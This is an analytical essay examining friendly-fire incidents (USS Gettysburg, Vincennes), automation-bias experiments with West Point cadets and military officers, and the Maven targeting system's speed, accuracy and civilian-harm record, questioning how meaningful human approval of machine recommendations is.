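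Several others had better information. By Eyer's account in Station HYPO, one operator on the cruiser had received a correct Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar, but did not speak up when the jet reappeared labelled as a missile. Another recognised the jet's radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the software. Someone on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but did not insist. This account suggests that one sailor shouting across the room might have prevented the engagement, although Eyer calls it "inevitable".

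U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three causes of the shootdown: too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up, and persisting, when a superior is about to make a mistake. The summary does not mention equipment.

Gettysburg had little practice working with the carrier. It had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist reports that the Navy had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days because it lacked a refuelling ship. Nobody on the carrier could recall anyone from Gettysburg's air defence team attending the briefing for the strike on Yemen. The cruiser's crew had only a few printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters.

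The chain of command made this worse. One commander, on the carrier, controlled the fighters, while Gettysburg controlled the missiles meant to protect the same ships. The group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate acts on the commander's general intent unless a superior objects. This resembles supervised autonomy, in which a human watches a system and can intervene, and it failed in a familiar way because the supervisor did not intervene in time. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. The admiral would have had about 40 seconds to recognise the mistake and get an order through. The silence of nearly five minutes afterwards is harder to excuse, since Gettysburg had a third friendly jet in its sights.

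### The Navy's verdict

The investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and that people at several levels could have prevented it. They judged the decision against all the information available to the captain, not only what reached him in that minute. They also found that the watch teams across the group had enough information and time to prevent it. This is plausible if Eyer's sources are right about the operators, but much of that information was known only to other people or stuck in the software.

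A new captain took over the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times (2025) says the previous captain left after a standard two-year tour, and Eyer agrees that the Navy did not formally fire anyone from the post, though some reports describe the change as a removal. The Navy blacked out the names and any punishments in the published report. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken action against all the operators involved, but saw no duty to publish the outcomes. Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* says such action could range from making someone requalify for a watch position to proceedings under military law. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

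So the Navy did hold people accountable for the shot, at least internally, though outsiders cannot tell who they were or how they were held accountable. Air Force Times reports that investigators found the jets' crews upset that nobody seemed to be held accountable or working to prevent a repeat.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, including faults beyond those on Gettysburg. For comparison, another F/A-18F the Truman lost on the same deployment cost just over $60 million. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. Shukla writes that in the short term the shootdown led to a sharp cut in flying and tighter rules for firing missiles.

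### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the crew of USS Vincennes, another Aegis cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year before.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, confirms the climb but only partly supports the claim about identification. The ship's recordings showed a steady climb and a civilian transponder code, but Aegis could not itself recognise the aircraft as an airliner. It displayed the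 data, and the crew had to work out what the aircraft was. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether it was climbing or descending, so the captain depended on what the sailors called out.

Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of bias against automation. That seems a stretch, because the sailors expected an attack and misread a console, and nothing suggests that they saw the correct altitude and distrusted it, as such a bias would require.

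The Vincennes crew had the right data and misread it, whereas the captain of Gettysburg lacked the data that would have identified the jets, partly because machines had failed to deliver it. This difference is important to the argument about autonomy.

### The Army's way and the Navy's way

In November 2024, a month before Gettysburg fired, Kahn and colleagues published a comparison of Patriot and Aegis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They included Vincennes in the comparison.

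Aegis and Patriot are technically similar. Both can identify contacts and engage threats automatically, or leave either job to the crew, but the Army and Navy use these options differently. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify each contact, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns that the IFF may well be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army tended to rely on the machine and the Navy on people, and that neither approach rules out disaster.

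Gettysburg supports the last part of that conclusion but suggests that the contrast between the services is less sharp. The investigators blamed "Expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew took the absence of a friendly reply as evidence of an enemy, which is close to the trust that the Army's inquiry found in Patriot crews in 2003. Sailors who have learned to distrust machines in general still need to know when a particular system has failed.

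Under the 1991 manual, crews who get no IFF reply from a contact should have other aircraft identify it visually, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Patriot's computer also counts a missing reply against an aircraft. When time is short, the Navy's human method and the Army's automatic one therefore treat a missing reply in much the same way.

The results cannot show which service's approach is safer. More than 30 Navy warships had fought in the region over about two years, and by the night of the shootdown the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times. One friendly aircraft lost and one near miss may be a better record than Patriot's two losses in eleven engagements, but a fair comparison would need to account for how many friendly flights came within reach of the ships and how many times the ships fired.

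In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogue 28 air defence systems and argue that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They say a person has real control only if they understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation, and can question the system's output. These conditions are a better way to compare the cases than asking who pressed the button. The team on Gettysburg did not meet the first two, because nobody had told them about the software faults and they did not know that their own aircraft were still flying. On the third, the captain had the authority to refuse and about a minute to do so, but lacked the information that would have given a reason to. The approval was close to nominal, but not entirely so, because others on watch had some of that information.

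### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

American forces have lost four more aircraft in friendly-fire incidents during the war with Iran, and much less is certain about these.

The three F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident, but did not name the weapon. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises later press reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Those reports rely on unnamed sources, and CENTCOM declined to comment on them.

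On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the coast of Oman and survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding that another US aircraft targeted the jet by mistake, after Iran sent drones and missiles towards ships in the area. It is not clear whether anything hit the F-16. *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that Iranian officials had already said an American aircraft was responsible, and that the Pentagon will now use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

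There is no public evidence that AI played a part in either incident. The incidents are also of little use for comparing people with machines, because it is not known what the people who fired could see or what their equipment indicated.

### Would a machine have held its fire?

A trained captain was in the loop and still shot at two friendly jets. That error is a reason to let the machine decide only if a machine working from the same faulty data would have been less likely to make it.

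The table makes that comparison for an automatic mode on Gettysburg and, in the last row, on Vincennes. The answers are inferred from the reported faults, because nobody has published a rerun of either incident with the automatic mode on.

| Error | Would a machine repeat it? |
|---|---|
| The jet's friendly IFF reply does not get through | Yes. The same software would be waiting for the same reply. |
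| The radar loses the jets during the helicopter landing and finds them again as new contacts | Perhaps. A good tracking program could predict where they would reappear. |
| The new watch team does not know that the IFF is failing | No, provided the software keeps a record of its own faults. |
| The crew believe that every friendly aircraft has landed | No, if the carrier's landing records reach the ship. |
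| An operator's report gets stuck in the software | Yes. |
| Nobody acts on a spoken warning over the radio | Yes, unless the machine can process speech. |
| Vincennes: sailors report a climbing aircraft as descending | No. The recorded altitudes were correct. |

A machine would therefore have avoided some mistakes, mainly ones of memory and reading. It does not hand over to a tired colleague halfway through the night, and expectation does not make it misread an aircraft as descending. But Eyer says Gettysburg's strike group was under orders to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". An automatic mode programmed with that order, and cut off from the jets' replies, would probably have fired too, and sooner than the captain did. It might also have fired at the third Super Hornet, which the crew left alone for reasons that remain unclear.

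The jets' flight paths are the best reason to doubt this. The jets were flying towards their own carrier at 300 knots, at 2,000 and 5,000 feet, and many anti-ship missiles fly much faster and lower. A machine with narrow criteria for what counts as a missile could have held its fire, but one with broad criteria could have fired on them, repeating Patriot's mistake with the Tornado in 2003. People write those criteria before the battle, so a machine can follow them perfectly and still be wrong.

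Knowing about the IFF fault would have made the lack of a reply weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose, with invented figures, that an approaching object is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and that missiles never reply. If the IFF works and friendly jets fail to reply only one time in 100, an object that doesn't reply has a 99 percent chance of being a missile. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, that chance falls to 67 percent, and one shot in three would be at a friendly jet. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a captain who wrongly believes the IFF works will greatly overestimate the chance of a missile, as will a program designed on the same assumption.

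A program that counted its own failures could make the correction itself, or it could warn the captain, who could then call the carrier or ask the radar plane for help. Most of the help automation could have given on Gettysburg was of this second kind, and none of it required taking the decision away from a person. The same is true of Vincennes, where a clear sign on the large screen that the aircraft was climbing might have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

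Supporters of autonomy can reply that warnings only help someone who has time to act on them. Aegis has an automatic mode for this reason, because a large salvo of missiles may not leave enough time. The argument is weaker when there are two contacts and a minute to think, which the investigators believed was enough time to get the decision right. A fully autonomous ship would also need a rule for what to do once it detects that its IFF is failing. If it holds fire, the next real missile may get through, but if it keeps firing, it will sooner or later hit a friendly aircraft. Which risk is worse depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying and how likely another attack is. On 21 December both changed within a few hours, so someone would have had to keep updating the ship's instructions.

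## The West Point experiment: do future officers follow wrong advice from a machine?

An experiment can test how different advice would change what people do, which an inquiry into a crew's past actions cannot. In May 2025 Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, advice, some of it wrong at random, and counted how often the cadets followed it. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?*, compares the cadets with civilians of similar age and education who did the same task.

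### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

The researchers e-mailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from an earlier nine-country survey that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They first had five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. Then came ten test rounds, which worked like this:

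1. The participant had 10 or 7 seconds to identify the aircraft.
2. A "team member" offered an identification. The survey chose at random whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right or wrong.
3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer was final. The first five rounds were easier, and a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. In the last five, the researchers hid one of the three features completely, so they counted mistakes only in the easier rounds.

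### Cadets followed about half as much wrong advice

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 easier rounds, or 3.9 percent. The civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9.0 percent.

Those percentages understate the risk because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers analysed 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. These rates are higher mostly because the AI was wrong about half the time, so leaving out the other rounds roughly doubles the rate. The plausible range for the cadets' true rate is 4.4 to 12.1 percent, while the civilians' range starts at 15.0 percent, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

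The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. The researchers report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the easier AI rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But the AI can have given correct advice in only about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or about 258. If the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of all 516 rounds, or 229, they rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations.

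That is hard to believe as a measure of distrust. Cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so correct advice must usually have confirmed what they already thought. The researchers write that they counted only advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals don't fit. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of every nine rounds, there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, including those where it agreed with the cadet. The researchers counted almost that many. Many of the "rejections" therefore seem to have been cases of agreement. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

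Cadets also took more notice of advisers with better credentials. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Civilians changed theirs about equally often under both descriptions. (The paper's summary statistics give higher overall rates of switching, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, but in much the same proportion.)

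### What this would mean over 1,000 recommendations

Suppose a machine that is right 90 percent of the time makes 1,000 recommendations. At the adjusted rates, the 100 wrong ones would lead cadets to switch to a wrong answer about 8 times and civilians about 18 times.

Those 8 are only a small part of the cadets' mistakes. If cadets misjudge 23 percent of aircraft on their own, as they did in practice, they will already agree with about 23 of the 100 wrong recommendations and start out wrong on about 207 of the 900 aircraft that the machine gets right. Based on the counts above, cadets switched to the right answer in roughly 11 percent of the rounds with correct advice. Switching at that rate would fix about 99 of the 207 mistakes and leave 108. Adding the 23 and the 8 brings the total to about 139 mistakes, compared with 230 for a cadet alone and 100 for the machine.

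The table repeats the calculation for a worse machine and a better one.

| Machine's accuracy | Mistakes by the machine alone | Mistakes by a cadet alone | Mistakes when the cadet decides with the machine's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 230 | 158 |
| 90% | 100 | 230 | 139 |
| 99% | 10 | 230 | 122 |

On these figures, giving the cadet the final decision reduces mistakes only if the machine is less than about 85 percent accurate. Above that, most mistakes come from cadets who keep a wrong answer when the machine has the right one. Automation bias, the usual objection to keeping a human in the loop, accounts for very few of them.

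The estimate is rough because the 11 percent comes from about 29 cases, practice was easier than the test, and the calculation assumes that people and machines misidentify different aircraft, though both may get a blurred picture wrong. Officers who worked with a machine that was right 99 percent of the time would also learn to defer to it. The task favours the machine, because the cadets could see nothing that the AI couldn't. By contrast, the officers who spared the second F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003 looked at flight data that contradicted the missile symbol on their screens.

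The US Navy already prefers the machine to act alone in some tasks. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of an F/A-18's catapult launch from a carrier. The flight manual tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" and watch closely, because the computer sets the angle of climb more reliably and a pilot who corrects it makes a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible for the aircraft throughout.

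### Why a real command post could be worse

The experiment probably understates automation bias, mainly because the participants never had a long run of good advice. The AI was wrong in about half the rounds, so anyone who checked the pictures had reason to distrust it within minutes. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people follow wrong advice more often when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, while Patriot crews were drilled for years to trust their system.

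The design also could not detect errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct an answer unless advice had arrived.

Only 0.1 percent of the course marks was at stake. Real consequences might make an officer more careful, but fatigue and fear could make one less careful. Nobody in the survey had a queue of targets waiting, as the staff in the 2026 war with Iran did. The cadets were also volunteers who had not yet served as officers. The researchers suggest repeating the test with sergeants, officers from other services, and people in the middle of their careers.

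The three years between the surveys are another problem. The researchers argue that identifying aircraft from pictures doesn't depend on technical knowledge, and that the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater knowledge reflects how much more people used AI by 2025, and their earlier study suggests that even a little knowledge changes how people respond to AI.

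### Was it the training?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes that earlier study, the full survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among those with some background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little become overconfident. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, beginners trust it too much, and experts know when to check.

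The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. It counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. There were also few people near the expert end, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

Among the cadets, 33 of 236 did so. This fits the researchers' suggestion that West Point's teaching protects its students. All cadets study the basics of AI, and the academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". The cadets were enthusiastic about AI but less likely than the civilians to think it more accurate than people. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training against automation bias "could be effective".

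Training may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. If knowledge of AI were the reason, people who knew more should have made fewer mistakes, but the adjusted analysis found no significant link. West Point also selects its students, and they may have tried harder. They were also better at the task. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. The adjusted West Point analysis still found a gap after accounting for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. A better test would teach a randomly chosen half of a class about automation bias and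 compare the two halves.

Horowitz and Kahn originally defended surveying the public partly by arguing that soldiers would perform this task no differently. The West Point results suggest that soldiers do perform it differently, whatever the reason, so experiments on civilians may exaggerate how readily trained officers follow a machine.

Training can also increase over-reliance, as it did for the Patriot crews. Kahn argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage over-reliance because they control their own training, equipment testing and procedures. If those procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, an officer who follows them will rely on it too much, even if the officer's own trust in it is well calibrated.

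### What senior officers say they trust

Senior officers may be warier of AI than cadets are. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. The next decade's generals and admirals will come from this group. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system in a large war and rated their trust in it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

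Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust fell most, to 0.47, when the system put the most civilians at risk. It did not depend on whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from any strike system with no human to hold accountable.

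In another experiment, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) varied whether the AI made battlefield or strategic decisions, and whether a person or a machine supervised it. Officers' trust fell most for strategic AI under machine supervision, by 18.8 percent compared with a neutral description. For battlefield AI under machine supervision, their support was higher than their trust. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they have doubts about. Such officers might approve a machine's recommendations because the military expects it, even if they have the time and skill to refuse.

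Both surveys used convenience samples, and the first drew fewer than 100 usable responses. According to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko repeated the first survey with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at civilian universities to become officers. These cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it helped the mission. This seems to conflict with the caution of the West Point cadets, but Lushenko measured what people say. In the West Point experiment, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, so a survey of trust may be a poor guide to who will make that mistake.

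### Israeli personnel were warier of the machine

In the largest experimental study of military people so far, *Black Box Warfare* (2026, Journal of Conflict Resolution), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage.

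*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

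The result counts against the common assumption that people will approve whatever a targeting system recommends. But comparing approval rates only shows which source people prefer. It doesn't measure how often they approve a strike on the wrong target. Extra detail could help an officer spot a mistake, or it could make a bad recommendation more persuasive. The West Point researchers note that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

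The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* reaches a similar conclusion to the Israeli study. The project put participants through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and recorded what they did. The results suggest that people may not always consider the software's data, although most researchers in the field assume they will at least do that.

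These findings are hard to reconcile with reports that Israeli officers approved Lavender's targets in 20 seconds. *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, says those reports are probably wrong and attributes the system's use to the level of certainty that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an experiment on individual officers would miss the most important decision, which their superiors had already made.

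Even a careful officer will make more mistakes if the machine supplies more targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human staff that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. If officers wrongly approved one percent of either list, the staff's list would lead to one mistaken strike a year and the machine's to about 180. Shereshevsky also worries about lawful strikes, since armies have often left legitimate targets alone partly because they could not attack them all.

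## The Maven targeting system: twenty people in place of two thousand

US forces relied on the Maven Smart System to help choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran. The software gathers intelligence on one map, suggests targets and the weapons to hit them with, and passes on the order to fire. Under US procedures a person approves each attack, so Maven is a decision-support system and not an autonomous weapon. Its best-known selling point is that about twenty people using it matched a targeting staff of about two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. If the twenty also chose targets as carefully, Maven would make almost all of a staff that size redundant.

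### From image to strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. At first the software only picked out objects in drone video. After Google left the project in 2018, the data-analysis company Palantir stepped in and built a map-based system around that software. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has added more since.

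The table follows a target through the system.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Combines satellite and drone images, radar and intercepted signals on one map | Decide which sources to admit |
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around a possible target and labels it | Confirm or reject the label |
| List | Sorts possible targets by type and ranks them by importance | Decide which are lawful and worth attacking |
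| Choose a weapon | Ranks the available aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike | Pick one |
| Approve | Passes the request up the chain of command | Say yes or no |
| Strike | Sends the order to the firing unit | Fire the weapon |
| Assess | Reviews damage reports and produces a new target list | Judge whether the strike worked |

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early exercise in North Carolina in 2020. The program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers in the command post looked at the picture and agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

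Before Maven, staff had to consult eight or nine separate systems to get this far, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (quoted in Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). In late 2024 the military also connected Anthropic's language model, Claude, to Maven. The journalist Katrina Manson, who published a book on Project Maven in 2026, explains that the language models speed up the work that follows detection, for instance by looking for patterns in thousands of detections, but don't find targets in images themselves (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*).

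### Where the figure of twenty comes from

The staffing claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a paper published that August by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to the paper, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the Iraq war's "time-critical targeting cell", which handled targets that had to be attacked quickly. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in American military history. The Corps's own cell had roughly 20 people, while the one in Iraq "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

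The Corps did this in exercises, not in combat. Its Scarlet Dragon exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Such exercises can test how fast a staff works, but not how well it avoids harming civilians, because no civilians live near the practice targets.

The comparison probably rests on the Corps's own figures, since Probasco's team received data from the Corps under a formal agreement and otherwise relied on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on watching one exercise in June 2023. The paper gives neither the figures nor their source. It is about how the Army developed the software, and Probasco considered the details of the system unsuitable for publication.

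The paper also does not define "performance". Elsewhere it describes the achievement as one of "efficiency", and says that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged it by the efficiency of targeting. This suggests that the Corps measured how many targets its staff could handle, or how fast. The paper does not report how many wrong targets either cell chose.

Later writers made the claim stronger. *What is Human in Judgment?*, the study of West Point cadets, cites Probasco when it reports that the Corps cut the time needed to "accurately target" by a factor of 100. Probasco's paper gives no such figure for time, and one hundred is the ratio between the two staff sizes. The study also added the word "accurately".

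The two numbers may not cover the same kinds of people either. The two thousand seem to include everyone who supported the cell in Iraq, but the twenty leave out the company employees who built the software. Those employees came from at least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, and some sat beside the soldiers during exercises. The twenty also leave out the people who labelled the training images. A single algorithm might need 10,000 such images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book.

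Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that staff used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software took over all the gathering, a staff of 2,000 could shrink to 60 and still do as much analysis. To reach the claimed 20, each person would have to analyse three times as fast, or the staff would have to do less analysis. Cukor was speaking loosely, so the 60 is only a guide, but it suggests that most of the reduction could be made without the analysis becoming less careful. Nobody has published the evidence needed to show the same for the cut from 60 to 20.

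### 13,000 targets in 38 days

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, according to a White House count of 8 April 2026. Klare reports that the targets included over 2,000 command posts and related sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

How much of this was due to Maven is uncertain. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed, but Manson points out in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that such numbers don't have to be the result of AI. A large force with plenty of missiles and a target list prepared in peacetime could also hit a great many targets in a day. Central Command says only that it uses a variety of AI tools and that these have cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.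 Manson's reporting identifies Maven as one of the tools. An opinion article by Hudson says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes.

The White House's figure averages about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes. The rate on the first day was one every 86 seconds. The table shows how much work a staff could put into each target at those rates if everyone worked 12 hours a day, only on targets that the force later struck.

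| People on the targeting staff | Work per target, 38-day average | Work per target, first day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 200 | 7 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 2,000 | 70 hours | 24 hours |

These times must cover everything from finding the target to assessing the damage. They would shrink to a third if the staff examined and rejected two candidates for every one they struck.

Central Command has not said how many people reviewed targets, but there were surely far more than twenty. Maven had over 20,000 users across the military in May 2025. Planners had also probably picked many of the first day's targets months earlier, with ample time to check them. Reviewers would have been under the most pressure later in the war and on moving targets, which nobody could have reviewed in advance.

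Adding staff doesn't help if one person has to approve every target. If one officer on each shift had approved them all, that officer would have had about four minutes per target on average, and 86 seconds on the first day. A command can avoid this by letting more officers approve strikes, but then no single officer sees the whole list.

The Army has been aiming for a much faster pace of 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported this goal from Probasco's paper. At that speed, a cell of twenty would have a combined 72 seconds of working time for each decision. Its approval would be nominal for anything that was not obvious at a glance.

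### How often Maven is right

In older US military tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. Its accuracy varied greatly with conditions. Manson's book, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), reports that the first models were less than 30 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain and occasionally less than 10. Models that were 70 percent accurate in Afghanistan were 30 percent accurate in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine in 2022, the software performed poorly with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets, and American staff had engineers retrain it overnight.

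These figures show why it matters that the human check is a real one. Imagine that the software draws 1,000 boxes and labels 600 of them correctly. An analyst who judges each box correctly 84 percent of the time will approve 504 of the good ones and 64 of the 400 bad ones, so about 11 percent of the approved list will be wrong. If the analyst approves everything, 40 percent will be wrong. With software that is right only 30 percent of the time, even the careful analyst's list will be about 31 percent wrong. (The calculation assumes that a box the software got wrong is no harder than usual for a person, which is probably too kind to the analyst.)

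The old figures are a poor guide to the system that US forces used against Iran. CSIS writes that by all accounts it has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no error rate, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. The improvements that officials have quantified are in speed. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. Manson also reports that the military adapted Maven's algorithms to run on drones and recognise Chinese destroyers, which they sometimes did in a demonstration in the summer of 2025.

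A better detection rate would not stop commanders from misjudging who is in a vehicle that the software has correctly detected. This may have happened in October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) includes the account of Barakat, a farm labourer who was in the vehicle and said the men were on their way home from work at an olive press. Barakat lost an arm and two of his friends died. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

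Errors can also build up between steps. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that these systems consist of several algorithms, each passing its errors to the next. Four steps that were each right 95 percent of the time would produce a correct result only 81 percent of the time, unless someone caught the errors along the way.

### Somalia before and after Maven

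Shabibi's article, which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to assess Maven's effect on civilian harm. Airwars records civilian casualties from local reports, official statements and other public sources. The Pentagon sent Maven to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017, and Shabibi compared the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

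| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The other 19 deaths reflect strikes that were deadlier on average. The evidence that strikes became deadlier is thin, because the shares in the last row amount to roughly 9 harmful strikes before Maven and a little over 30 after. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

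The number of strikes could have risen even without Maven. In 2017, before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that rule, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and relied more on private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges these changes. They also make the before-and-after comparison less clear, because the looser rules already applied during part of the "before" period.

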